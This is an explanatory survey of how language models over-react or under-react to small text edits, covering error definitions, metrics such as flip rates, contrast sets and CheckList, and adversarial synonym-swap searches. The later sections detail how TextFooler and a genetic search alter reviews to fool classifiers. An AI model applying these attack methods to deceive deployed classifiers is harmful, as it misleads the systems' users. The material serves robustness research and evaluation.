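# Over-sensitivity and under-sensitivity of language models to small edits of text

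## The two ways a model can fail on an edited text

A language model is over-sensitive if it changes its answer after a small edit that leaves the correct answer the same, and under-sensitive if it keeps its answer after a small edit that changes the correct answer. A test for one error can miss the other. For example, a model that answered "positive" to every film review would pass a test for over-sensitivity, because its answer would never change, but it would be wrong whenever an edit made a positive review negative.

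### Tasks and edits

Much of the research uses text classifiers, which are models that give a text one label from a fixed list. *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) used a simple one that labelled film reviews 1 for positive or 0 for negative. This task is called sentiment analysis, and the correct label for "This was a good movie" is positive.

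Three more tasks recur in the literature. In natural language inference, also known as textual entailment, the model gets a premise and a hypothesis, each a sentence, and must decide whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). For example, in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018), the premise "A runner wearing purple strives for the finish line" entails the hypothesis "A runner wants to head for the finish line".

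In paraphrase identification, the model decides whether two texts mean the same thing. For example, *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) includes the questions "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" and "What's the main difference between digital and analog?", which count as duplicates.

In reading comprehension, a model answers a question about a given paragraph. *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* (Welbl, Minervini and colleagues, 2020) uses a paragraph about a Spanish attack on Fort Caroline and asks for the fort's new name, which is "San Mateo". There is no fixed list of labels, since the model usually copies its answer from the paragraph, but researchers can still compare its answers before and after an edit.

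A perturbation, or edit, is a small, deliberate change to an input text. Some edits change single characters. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) changed "mood" to "mooP" in a news item, and its classifier then labelled the item science and technology instead of world news. A word-level edit replaces, adds or deletes whole words. In a review, the edits that matter most are those to sentiment-bearing words, such as "tasty" or "terrible", which express the writer's approval or disapproval.

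### Four outcomes for one review

Suppose a classifier correctly labels "This was a good movie" as positive, and someone then replaces the word "good". The true label of the new sentence is the one a careful human reader would give, and the classifier's answer may differ from it.

| Edited review | Model still answers "positive" | Model now answers "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| "This was a great movie" (true label still positive) | Correct | Over-sensitivity |
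| "This was a bad movie" (true label now negative) | Under-sensitivity | Correct |

Real models make both errors. When Alzantot and colleagues replaced "runner" with "racer" in the hypothesis above, their model switched from entailment to contradiction. Few readers would say the edited hypothesis contradicts the premise, even if they doubted that every runner is a racer. Chen and colleagues replaced "difference" with "sameness" in the first of the two questions about analog and digital systems. Their model, a version of Google's BERT, still labeled the questions duplicates, and its confidence rose from 92.2% to 97.6%.

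Let x be the original text and x′ the edited one. Let f(x) be the model's answer and O(x) the true label. O stands for "oracle", which *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) describes as a human decision-maker or the unknown correct function that a model is supposed to learn.

- Over-sensitivity: f(x′) ≠ f(x), while O(x′) = O(x).
- Under-sensitivity: f(x′) = f(x), while O(x′) ≠ O(x).

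Researchers usually also require the model to be right on the original text, so that f(x) = O(x). Without this condition, a changed answer could be a correction, as when a model misjudges a review but gets the edited version right. With it, both lines imply that the model is wrong about the edited text, or f(x′) ≠ O(x′).

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, impose two further conditions on under-sensitivity. The edited input must still have a label that people can agree on. This rules out gibberish, and in reading comprehension it would rule out a question like "Who built the monks?", which one of the automatic edits in Welbl and colleagues produced. The edit must also be small. Otherwise, replacing a positive review with an unrelated negative one that the model misjudges as positive would count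 as under-sensitivity, even though the mistake has nothing to do with editing.

With more than two labels, a model in the bottom right cell of the table can still be wrong. For example, if an edit changes the correct label from "entailment" to "contradiction", a natural language inference model may change its answer from "entailment" to "neutral". Neither formula covers this case. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, a survey by Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), therefore requires the model to switch to the correct new label after a label-changing edit.

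Jacobsen and colleagues point out that one wrong answer can also count as either error, depending on the text it is compared with. For example, a classifier might label "good movie" and "bad movie" correctly but label "poor movie" positive. It is over-sensitive to the edit from "bad" to "poor", because its answer changed although the true label did not. It is under-sensitive to the edit from "good" to "poor", because its answer stayed the same although the true label changed. Tests for the two errors have different starting points and search for different edits, so they can find different mistakes.

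Both formulas compare labels, and an edit can change a text's meaning without changing its true label. For example, Ebrahimi and colleagues took a review that called "Enigma" a good name for a deliberately obtuse film and replaced "good" with "terrific". This strengthened the praise for the name, but the review was as negative as before. The edit counts as meaning-preserving for this task because the true label stayed the same. An edit is meaning-changing if it changes the true label.

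### Why text is not like images

The practice of attacking models with tiny changes comes from image recognition. *Elephant in the Room* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) retells the best-known example, in which an image classifier labels a picture of a panda as a gibbon after a little noise is added. People cannot see the noise and the picture still shows a panda, so the new label must be wrong, and nobody needs to check it.

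A small edit to a text can change its correct label. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts, the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter. Alzantot and colleagues note that every word replacement is visible, and a single one can reverse the meaning of the whole text. Ebrahimi and colleagues expect a model to predict a different label when "good" is changed to "bad" in "this was a good movie", so a changed prediction is not in itself an error. Xu and colleagues add that attacks on text would be trivial if the correct label did not have to stay the same, because a program could replace "amazing" with "awful" and claim success. They think human judges should decide whether the label has stayed the same.

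Early researchers did not always check whether an edit had changed the correct answer. The program that Papernot and colleagues wrote changed about nine words on average in reviews of about 71 words, and their classifier then gave the opposite answer on every review in the training set. One edited review began "Excellent wouldn't rent this one", which is poor English but still sounds like a complaint. However, the program favoured words with strongly positive connotations, and after nine such replacements some negative reviews may really have become positive, or at least unreadable. We therefore don't know how many of the classifier's changed answers were errors.

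Spelling mistakes come closer to the invisible noise of the panda picture, because readers see them but read past them. In a test by Ebrahimi and colleagues, crowd workers correctly classified 87.49% of clean news items and 85.71% of items with altered characters. Small changes to an image can also change its correct label. Tramèr and colleagues turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels, though changing the label of an ordinary photograph takes much more than faint noise.

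### Where the names come from

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, separated the two errors for text by comparing a pair of images with a pair of sentences. The images looked the same to people but different to a model, a weakness Jia and Liang called oversensitivity. The sentences were "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881". These mean different things, and Jia and Liang used the term overstability for a model's tendency to treat them as the same. One reason for their interest in overstability was that computers were not good at producing reliable paraphrases, the natural counterpart of image noise, because most edits to a sentence change its meaning.

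Jia and Liang's own experiment fits the table awkwardly. They added to each paragraph a sentence that resembled the question but didn't answer it, so the true answer stayed the same while the models' answers changed. By the formulas above, that is over-sensitivity. Jia and Liang called it overstability because they were describing the cause, which was that the models could not tell the added sentence from one that answered the question. Welbl and colleagues later counted the same experiment among tests of oversensitivity. The formulas depend only on whether the answers change, which an observer can check without a theory of why.

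Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, defined the two failures by the type of edit. Their "Should-Not-Change" edits include rewording "She bought a bike" as "She purchased a bicycle". Their "Should-Change" edits include turning "You need to install Ubuntu" into "You need to uninstall Ubuntu". Because a dialogue system has no single correct reply, they required only that the reply change after a Should-Change edit. This weak requirement closely matches the formula for under-sensitivity.

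Later papers used other names for these failures. For images, Jacobsen and colleagues called networks "too sensitive" to some changes and "too invariant" to others. An adversarial example is an input built to make a model fail. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) divided such inputs into "perturbation-based" ones, which exploit over-sensitivity, and "invariance-based" ones, which exploit under-sensitivity. Tramèr and colleagues preferred to call the first kind "sensitivity-based". Welbl and colleagues wrote "undersensitivity". Chen and colleagues thought the existing names confusing and proposed "fickle" for a model that changes its answer too easily and "obstinate" for one that does not change it when it should. More recently, *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) used "over-robustness" for models that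 still produce the usual solution after most of the task description has been removed.

### Why over-sensitivity got most of the attention

The main reason is that over-sensitivity is easier to count. Tramèr and colleagues explain that, in the broadest sense, an adversarial example is any input x′ built so that f(x′) ≠ O(x′). Checking this requires the true label O(x′), which in practice means asking people, and that is slow and expensive when a search goes through thousands of candidates. Researchers therefore limited themselves to small changes and assumed that these keep the true label. Under that assumption, a computer can compare f(x′) with f(x) and count every difference as an error without knowing O(x′). Jacobsen and colleagues also say that small perturbations are appealing because they make robustness measurable.

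Unlike over-sensitivity, under-sensitivity can be detected only if someone supplies the true label of the edited text. When a model gives the same answer before and after an edit, comparing the two answers doesn't show whether the second is wrong.

Wang and colleagues describe how research on text adopted the assumption along with the methods. The assumption is much less justified for a word swap than for faint noise. Niu and Bansal (2018), Welbl and colleagues (2020) and Chen and colleagues (2022) all noted that most earlier work had looked only for answers that changed when they should not.

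This habit is harder to justify for text than for images. A harmless edit requires a good synonym or paraphrase, and Welbl and colleagues call the available sources of both incomplete and noisy. A harmful edit can be as simple as putting another name into a question, and a program can collect thousands of names from Wikipedia. Such edits sometimes fail to change the correct answer. For example, Chen and colleagues give the premise "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun", which entails that we should have some outdoor activities. It still does when "great" is replaced with "bad". But replacing a word with its synonym can also change the correct answer by accident, so people need to check both kinds of test.

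Fields differed in which failure they studied more. *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021) reports that automated essay scoring already had a literature on overstability but much less work on oversensitivity.

The one-sided focus has carried over to large language models. *Brittlebench* (2026) measures how much their performance shifts under edits that preserve meaning. *perturber* (2026) provides a standard catalogue of 68 perturbations, all intended to preserve meaning. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines robustness as keeping correct behaviour under small or insignificant changes. This stability is worth measuring, but a model can have it for bad reasons. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) notes that a model producing generic, template-like replies would look perfectly stable without being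 sensitive to any edit. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) calls for models both to behave the same when only the wording changes and to refuse or give a warning when an edit has left the question without an answer.

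## How both errors are counted together

Suppose two classifiers, A and B, correctly label the same 100 film reviews as positive. A tester makes two new versions of each review. One has a harmless edit, such as replacing "good" with "great". The other has a reversing edit, such as replacing "good" with "bad", which makes the true label negative. Model A changes its answer on 5 of the harmless edits and keeps it on 40 of the reversing ones. Model B changes its answer on 20 of the harmless edits and keeps it on 10 of the reversing ones.

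Over all 200 edited reviews, A makes 45 errors and B makes 30. If only the harmless edits were tested, A would rank first, with 5 errors to B's 20.

### Flip rates and their average

The basic count is the flip rate, for which the tester chooses the edits without consulting the model:

flip rate = (edited texts with f(x′) ≠ f(x)) ÷ (all edited texts)

A flip is an error after a harmless edit and the right response after a reversing one. With two labels, and counting only texts whose originals the model got right, this gives three measures:

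- Over-sensitivity rate: the flip rate on harmless edits, which is 5/100 for A and 20/100 for B.
- Under-sensitivity rate: 1 minus the flip rate on reversing edits, which is 40/100 for A and 10/100 for B.
- Average error: the sum of these two rates, divided by 2.

In the table, model C is the classifier described earlier that answers "positive" to every text, and so never fails on a harmless edit.

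| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-sensitivity rate | 5% | 20% | 0% |
| Under-sensitivity rate | 40% | 10% | 100% |
| Average error | 22.5% | 15% | 50% |
| Reviews handled correctly on both edits | 55–60% | 70–80% | 0% |

A model that changed its answer after every edit would have the opposite error rates to model C and the same average of 50%. A model that tossed a coin would also average about 50%. An average error near 50% therefore means the model responds to the edits no better than chance.

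Real systems can also become more stable without becoming more correct. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested multiple-choice questions with their options in different orders, a harmless edit. One remedy, combining the model's probabilities for an order and its reverse, made answers change less often, but for about 39% of the questions whose answers stopped changing, the final answer was wrong.

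Averaging the two error rates rather than pooling the errors matters when a test has more of one kind of edit than the other. If a test had 900 harmless edits and 100 reversing ones, model C would be right on 90% of the edited texts, but its average error rate would be 50%.

The plain average gives both errors equal weight. If an over-sensitive error mattered more than twice as much as an under-sensitive one, model A would be the better choice, since its 15 fewer over-sensitive errors would outweigh its 30 extra under-sensitive ones. The same holds if harmless edits are more than twice as common as reversing ones where the model is used. Both rates are therefore worth publishing along with their average.

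Counting flips also misses smaller changes. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compared to What?* that a model's probability for "yes" can fall from 95% to 85% without a flip. They recommend also comparing the probabilities where a model provides them.

### Paired accuracy and contrast sets

Paired accuracy is the share of items on which the model is right on the original and on every edited version:

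paired accuracy = (items with every version right) ÷ (all items)

The two error rates do not determine it, because they don't show whether the errors fall on the same reviews. Model A fails on 5 harmless edits and 40 reversing ones. If the 5 reviews are all among the 40, it handles 60 reviews correctly. If none of them are, it handles 55. For B the same reasoning gives 70 to 80. In general, with over-sensitivity rate o and under-sensitivity rate u, both taken over the same correctly labelled originals:

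1 − (o + u) ≤ share right on both edits ≤ 1 − max(o, u)

The lower limit is zero if o + u exceeds 1. Model B scores higher than Model A on this measure wherever its errors fall, because B's lowest possible score is above A's highest.

Accuracy alone gives only a range for the number of pairs a model gets entirely right. Johnson and Marasović (2023) showed in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* that a model that answers correctly on *a* of the 2*n* texts in *n* pairs gets at least *a* − *n* pairs entirely right (or zero, if *a* is below *n*) and at most *a*/2. Model A has 155 right answers on its 100 pairs of edited reviews, so from its accuracy alone we would know only that it gets between 55 and 77 pairs entirely right.

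The best-known use of paired accuracy is the consistency score of contrast sets. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, asked researchers who knew a dataset well to edit some of its test items by hand, usually so that the true label changed. Each original and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model gets credit for the set only if it gets every item right. The Aspect Robustness Score, used for reviews that judge several things at once, follows the same rule.

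Gardner and colleagues edited 488 film reviews and tested a BERT model on both versions. It was right on 93.8% of the originals and 84.2% of the edited reviews. Its consistency, the share of reviews it got right in both versions, was 77.8%. People were right on 94.3% of the originals and 93.9% of the edited reviews, so the edited reviews were not simply harder to read.

That consistency is close to the minimum possible given the two accuracies (93.8 + 84.2 − 100 = 78.0), with a small difference because the first figure comes from the full test set. The model therefore almost never got both versions of a review wrong. On roughly 22% of the pairs, it got one version right and the other wrong. Since the two versions have opposite labels, it must have given both the same answer, so this percentage is a measure of under-sensitivity.

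Some papers report this share directly. *VisualFLIP* (2026), a test with edited images, takes the pairs where the model gets at least one version right and defines the "collapse rate" as the share of these where it gives the same answer to both versions although the true answers differ. The formula works equally well for text.

Johnson and Marasović added a way to judge whether a model's consistency is high or low for its accuracy. They calculate how consistent the model would be if its right answers were spread at random across the pairs. Two of the models that Gardner and colleagues tested had nearly equal consistency, at 17.3% and 17.6%. The first was a parser that had to decide, for example, whether "with" belongs to "talks" or to "demanded" in "They demanded talks with great urgency". It was right on about 55% of the texts, so a random spread would have given about 31% consistency. Its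 actual consistency was far lower because it rarely changed its decision when the words after "with" changed. The second model, which answered reading questions, was right on only 40% of texts, and its consistency was slightly better than random. This comparison assumes that all texts are equally difficult, which Johnson and Marasović acknowledge is untrue.

All paired scores have two limitations. First, the scores fall as sets get larger. A model that has a 90% chance of being right on each text, independently of the others, gets 81% of pairs fully right but only 59% of sets of five. Second, a contrast set tests only for under-sensitivity if all its edits reverse the correct answer. To catch both errors, each set also needs an edit that leaves the answer unchanged.

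### CheckList's tests

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) took another approach, borrowed from software testing. Its method, CheckList, has two types of test that compare a model's outputs before and after an edit.

An invariance test uses edits that should not change the model's answer, such as changing "Cuba" to "Canada" in a tweet to an airline. The model fails if its answer changes and its probability moves by more than 0.1. A tiny shift that flips the answer between two nearly tied labels is therefore not a failure, so the failure rate can be lower than the flip rate on the same edits.

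A directional expectation test uses edits that should move the output in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive, and the model fails if the score rises by more than 0.1. Ribeiro and colleagues tested Google's commercial sentiment model in 2019, and it failed 34.6% of the tests with added negative phrases and 16.2% of the invariance tests that swapped one neutral word for another.

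The second of those two figures is an over-sensitivity rate, but the first counts only scores that move the wrong way, so it doesn't measure under-sensitivity. A model whose score doesn't move at all passes the test with "You are lame.", so model C would pass every test of both types.

Other directional tests do catch under-sensitivity, because they specify the new label. In paraphrase identification, changing a person's name in only one of two questions should make them non-duplicates. A BERT model failed 35.1% of these tests, and RoBERTa, a similar model with improved training, failed 30.1%. The matching invariance test changes the name in both questions, which should make no difference to the label. The models failed this test less often, at 11.8% and 9.4%, so running it alone would have missed the larger problem.

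Neither type of test needs true labels for the original texts, so Ribeiro and colleagues could use unlabelled tweets. But the tests check only how two outputs relate, not whether either is correct, as *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) notes in applying the same idea to models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. A model passes if it calls a complaint positive both before and after a typo is added. CheckList also has a third type, the minimum functionality test, which uses simple sentences with known labels, such as "The food is not poor." A model that always gave the same answer would fail many of these tests.

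### Three traps in the counts

Many papers report only the accuracy drop, meaning accuracy on the originals minus accuracy on the edited texts. Let L be the number of right answers that became wrong after the edit, G the number of wrong answers that became right, and N the number of texts. Then:

accuracy drop = (L − G) ÷ N

When accuracy is compared before and after editing, answers that become wrong cancel out answers that become right. Suppose that 50 of 100 reviews are positive and 50 are negative, and an editor reverses the sentiment of every one. Model C labels every review positive, both before and after the edits. It is right on the 50 positive originals, and then on the 50 reviews that have become positive. Its accuracy is 50% both times, so the drop is zero even though its answers never changed in response to the edits.

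Harmless edits can also change individual answers while leaving overall accuracy almost level. One edit from the *perturber* catalogue did this, changing about fifty answers per model. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* when they reworded requests to models that call software tools. The accuracy of Gemini 3.5 Flash stayed between about 80% and 82% under four harmless wordings. The spread of its results implies that roughly 3% to 4% of outcomes differed between any two wordings, and that most of the gains and losses offset each other.

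A better measure of damage is L ÷ B, where B is the number of originals the model got right. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026), which tests models that write checks for chip designs, reports this figure beside the accuracy change, since accuracy can rise even when many right answers become wrong. The denominator should also exclude texts the edit didn't change, as *TokDrift* (2025) does for computer code. If only 100 of 1,000 reviews contain "good", and replacing it with "great" makes 20 right answers wrong, the error rate is 20%, not 2%.

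*TIVS* (2026) points out that when a task has two labels, every flip either makes a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. With more than two labels, a changed answer can still be wrong. Suppose that an edit turns 100 entailments into contradictions, and the model answers "entailment" on 10, "neutral" on 30 and "contradiction" on 60. The formula gives an under-sensitivity rate of 10%, but the model is wrong on 40% of the edited texts. For such tasks, the error rate against the new true label should replace the under-sensitivity rate in the average and in the limits on paired accuracy.

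The last problem is that many language models can give different answers to the same text. Ok and colleagues asked three GPT models the same multiple-choice questions twice, and then again with the options reordered. GPT-6.1 Sol changed 1.7% of its answers on repetition and 1.6% after reordering. GPT-5.6 Terra changed 6.2% and 6.7%, and GPT-6 Luna changed 16.8% and 21.0%. Reordering clearly added to the random variation only for GPT-6 Luna, but the flip rate after reordering would by itself have made all three models look sensitive to the order of the options.

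This variation can be much smaller. When Chen, Qian and colleagues set their models to always pick the most likely next word, only 0.7% to 2.7% of tasks changed between success and failure at any point in ten runs. Testers need to measure this variation for their own model and settings by running the unedited texts at least twice.

A model that always gives the same answer to the same text may still react to almost any rewording, which makes it hard to say what caused a changed answer. Yang and colleagues changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed its answer on 14.1%, and the difference between the two rates was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers therefore suggest comparing a targeted edit with a paraphrase that alters about the same number of words.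 The comparison is just as useful for edits that change the correct answer, since an unstable model will sometimes switch to the new correct answer by luck.

### Worst case and average case

All the rates so far use edits that someone fixed in advance. They estimate the average case, which is the chance that the model errs on a typical edit of a certain kind. An adversarial attack instead tries many edits on each text, using the model's responses to look for one that makes it fail. The result is the attack success rate:

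attack success rate = (correctly answered texts for which the search finds a failing edit) ÷ (all correctly answered texts)

The worst-case error rate is the share of texts for which at least one allowed edit would cause an error. It can be much higher than the error rate on randomly chosen edits. For example, a review with five replaceable words, each with three synonyms, has 1,023 edited versions. If the model fails on just one of them, a random edit would reveal the failure about once in a thousand tries, but the review would still count as a full error in the worst-case rate.

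Model A fails on 5% of single harmless edits. If a tester tried 20 edits on every review and the failures were independent, about 64% of the reviews would have at least one failure. In practice, failures cluster on the same items, so this share grows more slowly. When Ok and colleagues raised the number of option orders from 4 to 24, the share of questions with any change of answer rose only from 37.7% to 47.2%. Still, two flip rates are comparable only if both tests tried the same number of edits per text.

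Published attack success rates are hard to compare because authors use different formulas. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 texts right and an attack breaks 450 of those, the formula above gives 50%. *TextDecepter* (2020) subtracts accuracy after the attack from accuracy before it, which gives 45%. *LimeAttack* (2023) divides all wrong answers after the attack by the total number of texts, which gives 55% because it includes the 100 texts the model got wrong before the attack.

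The attack success rate also depends on how many times the attacker may query the model. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) points out that a model looks more robust when fewer queries are allowed, and that the field has no agreed limit. The rate can understate the worst case because a search may miss edits that would make the model fail. It can also overstate the worst case if some of the "harmless" edits changed the true label.

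A search can also look for under-sensitivity, by trying edits meant to change the correct answer until it finds one where the model keeps its old answer. Chen and colleagues ran both searches on a BERT model for natural language inference. The synonym search (for over-sensitivity) succeeded 36.6% of the time, and the antonym search (for under-sensitivity) 57.5%. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the synonym search could replace any number of words and the antonym search only one. The antonym figure also includes any replacements that left the true label unchanged.

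*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) took each model's worst result over a fixed list of edits to each text, because a full search would have needed too many queries for so large a comparison. A model could therefore do worse on edits outside that list.

Whether the worst-case or average-case estimate is more useful depends on who makes the edits. A spammer will keep editing a message until it gets past the filter, so the worst case matters. Ordinary users don't search for failures, and Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, argue that adversarial edits are rare in real use, so they tested random edits instead. Even in this average case, their BERT model, an older one, did poorly. Its accuracy on film reviews fell from 92.2% to 87.6% when they repeated a random word, and to 67.5% when they replaced words with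 synonyms from a dictionary database.

An average also depends on which edits go into it. Gardner and colleagues call contrast sets "almost the methodological opposite" of adversarial examples, and they told their editors not to consult a model while writing, so that the edits would not target one model's weaknesses. But the editors chose edits that tested the skills they cared about, and users may make different ones. So a consistency of 77.8% is an estimate for edits of that kind, and it doesn't measure how often the model would fail on the reviews people actually write.

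## Automated searches for harmless word swaps, and whether readers find them harmless

Most worst-case tests of text classifiers search for synonym swaps. A program replaces words in a correctly labelled review with near-synonyms until the classifier's answer changes. The program can't check whether the review's true label has stayed the same, so it relies on rough proxies, such as word-similarity scores. Its success rate is less trustworthy when those proxies are poor.

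### How TextFooler works

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced the best-known of these programs, TextFooler. It doesn't look inside the classifier. It only sends in texts and reads off the probability of each label. Suppose the classifier has correctly labelled a film review negative. TextFooler then takes four steps:

1. It ranks the words. It deletes each word in turn and records how far the probability of "negative" falls:

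   importance of a word = P(negative, full review) − P(negative, review without the word)

To change a classifier's answer from negative to positive, TextFooler first ranks the words in the text by how much deleting each one lowers the probability of "negative". If the deletion alone changes the answer to positive, the program adds the rise in the probability of "positive" to the word's score. It then removes function words such as "the" and "when" from the ranking. For the top word, it takes up to 50 nearest neighbours as possible replacements, using word vectors (lists of numbers that place related words close together) whose makers pulled synonyms together and pushed antonyms apart. It drops any replacement that is a different part of speech from the original word. It also puts each replacement into the text, compares the versions with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a Google model that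 turns a passage into a single vector, and drops replacements that lower the similarity too far. It then tests the rest on the classifier. If any of them changes the answer, TextFooler picks the one with the highest sentence similarity and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the replacement that lowers the probability of "negative" the most and moves on to the next word in the ranking.

One film review originally read "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality". TextFooler replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully". The classifier, an LSTM (an older type of network that reads a text word by word), changed its label from negative to positive. The edited sentence is still a complaint, so the classifier was over-sensitive to the edit.

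Jin and colleagues ran the program on 1,000 texts from each of several datasets. These are the results for BERT on the three sets of reviews:

| Reviews | Average length | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, single sentences | 20 words | 86.0% | 11.5% | 86.6% | 16.7% |
| Film reviews, full length (IMDB) | 215 words | 90.9% | 13.6% | 85.0% | 6.1% |
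| Reviews of businesses (Yelp) | 152 words | 97.0% | 6.6% | 93.2% | 13.9% |

The LSTM did even worse, falling from 89.8% to 0.3% accuracy on the full-length film reviews after changes to 5.1% of the words, or about 11 per review.

### The genetic search, and an unfair comparison

TextFooler never reverses a swap. The earlier program by Alzantot and colleagues imitates natural selection by keeping many edited versions of a review at once. It starts with 60 versions, each with one swap. For each swap, it picks a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours, and finds its eight nearest neighbours. It uses a language model to select the four that best fit the surrounding text, then inserts the one that most raises the probability of the wrong label.

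If no version fools the classifier, the program creates a new generation. It randomly picks pairs of versions as parents, favoring those that came closer to fooling the classifier. Each word in a child comes from one of its two parents at random, and the program then makes one more swap. The search stops after 20 generations or once it would have to change more than 20% of the words.

Alzantot and colleagues attacked an LSTM that classified IMDB reviews with 90% accuracy. The search succeeded on 97% of 1,000 correctly labelled reviews and changed 14.7% of the words on average. A simpler version that made the same kind of swap one after another, without breeding, succeeded on only 52%. In one review, the search turned "terrible acting, terrible plot" into "horrific acting, horrific plot" and made a few similar swaps. The LSTM's prediction changed from negative with 78% confidence to positive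 with 60% confidence.

Jin and colleagues reported that TextFooler succeeded 99.7% of the time against an LSTM on the same dataset while changing only 5.1% of words, which made it look like the better search. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, pointed out that the two programs also had different rules about which swaps were allowed. For example, TextFooler accepted a word similarity of 0.5, while the genetic search required 0.75. When they ran both searches against BERT under TextFooler's rules, the genetic search succeeded 95.0% of the time and TextFooler's 91.1%. The genetic search also had the higher success rate under much stricter rules, although it needed over 40 times as many queries to the model. TextFooler's higher published score came from its looser rules, so the quality of the swaps it makes is important.

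### When readers check the swaps

Both teams asked readers to label their edited reviews, and most of the labels matched those of the originals. Jin and colleagues mixed 100 film-review sentences edited to fool the LSTM with the originals and had two judges label them all. The labels for the edited and original sentences agreed 92% of the time. Alzantot and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to label 100 edited reviews, and 92.3% of the answers matched the original sentiment.

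Both teams also asked people to compare the original and edited texts. Jin and colleagues' judges rated the similarity of the film sentences at 0.91 on average, on a scale from 0 (dissimilar) to 1 (similar). Morris and colleagues thought this test too easy to pass, because two texts that differ by only a few words can look similar but mean different things. They instead asked readers how much they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and the genetic search's 2.70, both well below the 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues proposed as a minimum.

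Some of the edits clearly changed the meaning of the text. One positive review said that the filmmakers "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler changed this to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT's classification changed to negative. A reader might well consider the edited review negative too, in which case the search counted a correct classification as an error.

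Morris and colleagues then used readers' ratings to choose stricter limits. They raised the minimum word similarity to 0.9 and the minimum sentence similarity to 0.98, and they added a grammar checker. Readers now agreed, on average, that the edits preserved the meaning. BERT also proved much harder to fool:

| Reviews | Success with TextFooler's rules | Success with stricter rules | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating after |
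|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, single sentences | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Film reviews, full length | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Reviews of businesses | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |

The limit on word similarity caused most of the drop in the success rate. With only the other two rules in place, the rate rose again to between 53% and 87% on these reviews. The grammar checker changed the success rate by only about one percentage point.

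A strict filter discards some good swaps along with the bad, so the missing 70 to 90 percentage points were not all bad edits. Requiring a swap to preserve the meaning is also stricter than requiring it to keep the label. Results under the stricter rules show how much over-sensitivity one search can find among very close synonyms. In one of the remaining failures, BERT correctly labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" negative, but switched to positive when "film" was changed to "films".

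### The claim that BERT is robust

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) estimated in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* that 96% to 99% of successful attacks fail to preserve meaning. They tested four programs, TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE, on news items and short Yelp reviews. PWWS takes synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet, while BERT-Attack and BAE use BERT itself to suggest words that fit the context.

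Readers saw one swap at a time, highlighted in a fragment of about 11 words, and rated how strongly they agreed, on a seven-point scale, that it preserved the fragment's meaning. TextFooler did best, but only 24% of its swaps scored above 5 ("somewhat agree"). The share was 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE.

Hauser and colleagues counted an attack as valid only if every swap in it was valid. Let *v* be the share of valid swaps and *p*(*i*) the share of attacks that make *i* swaps. Then, if swaps are independent of each other:

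share of valid attacks = *p*(1)·*v* + *p*(2)·*v*² + *p*(3)·*v*³ + …

If a single swap has a 24% chance of being valid (*v*), an attack with two swaps has about a 6% chance, and one with three has about a 1% chance. Since most attacks change several words, the estimated share of valid attacks was about 4% for TextFooler and about 1% for BAE.

This calculation could be wrong in either direction. Hauser and colleagues think it overestimates the share of valid attacks, because readers probably become less forgiving as changes accumulate. But good swaps may cluster in texts whose words have close synonyms, in which case the formula would underestimate that share. More importantly, the estimate doesn't measure how often the true label changed, because a single poor swap makes an attack invalid even if readers would still agree on whether the review is positive.

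Hauser and colleagues also note that TextFooler's sentence-similarity check compares each new version with the previous one, not the original, so a review can drift a long way in small steps that each pass the check. They removed the word-level drift by comparing every version with the original, at the same similarity limits. TextFooler's success rate then fell from 90.5% to 49.2% on the Yelp reviews and from 85.0% to 25.0% on the news items. At higher limits, it fell to 11.1% and 7.5%.

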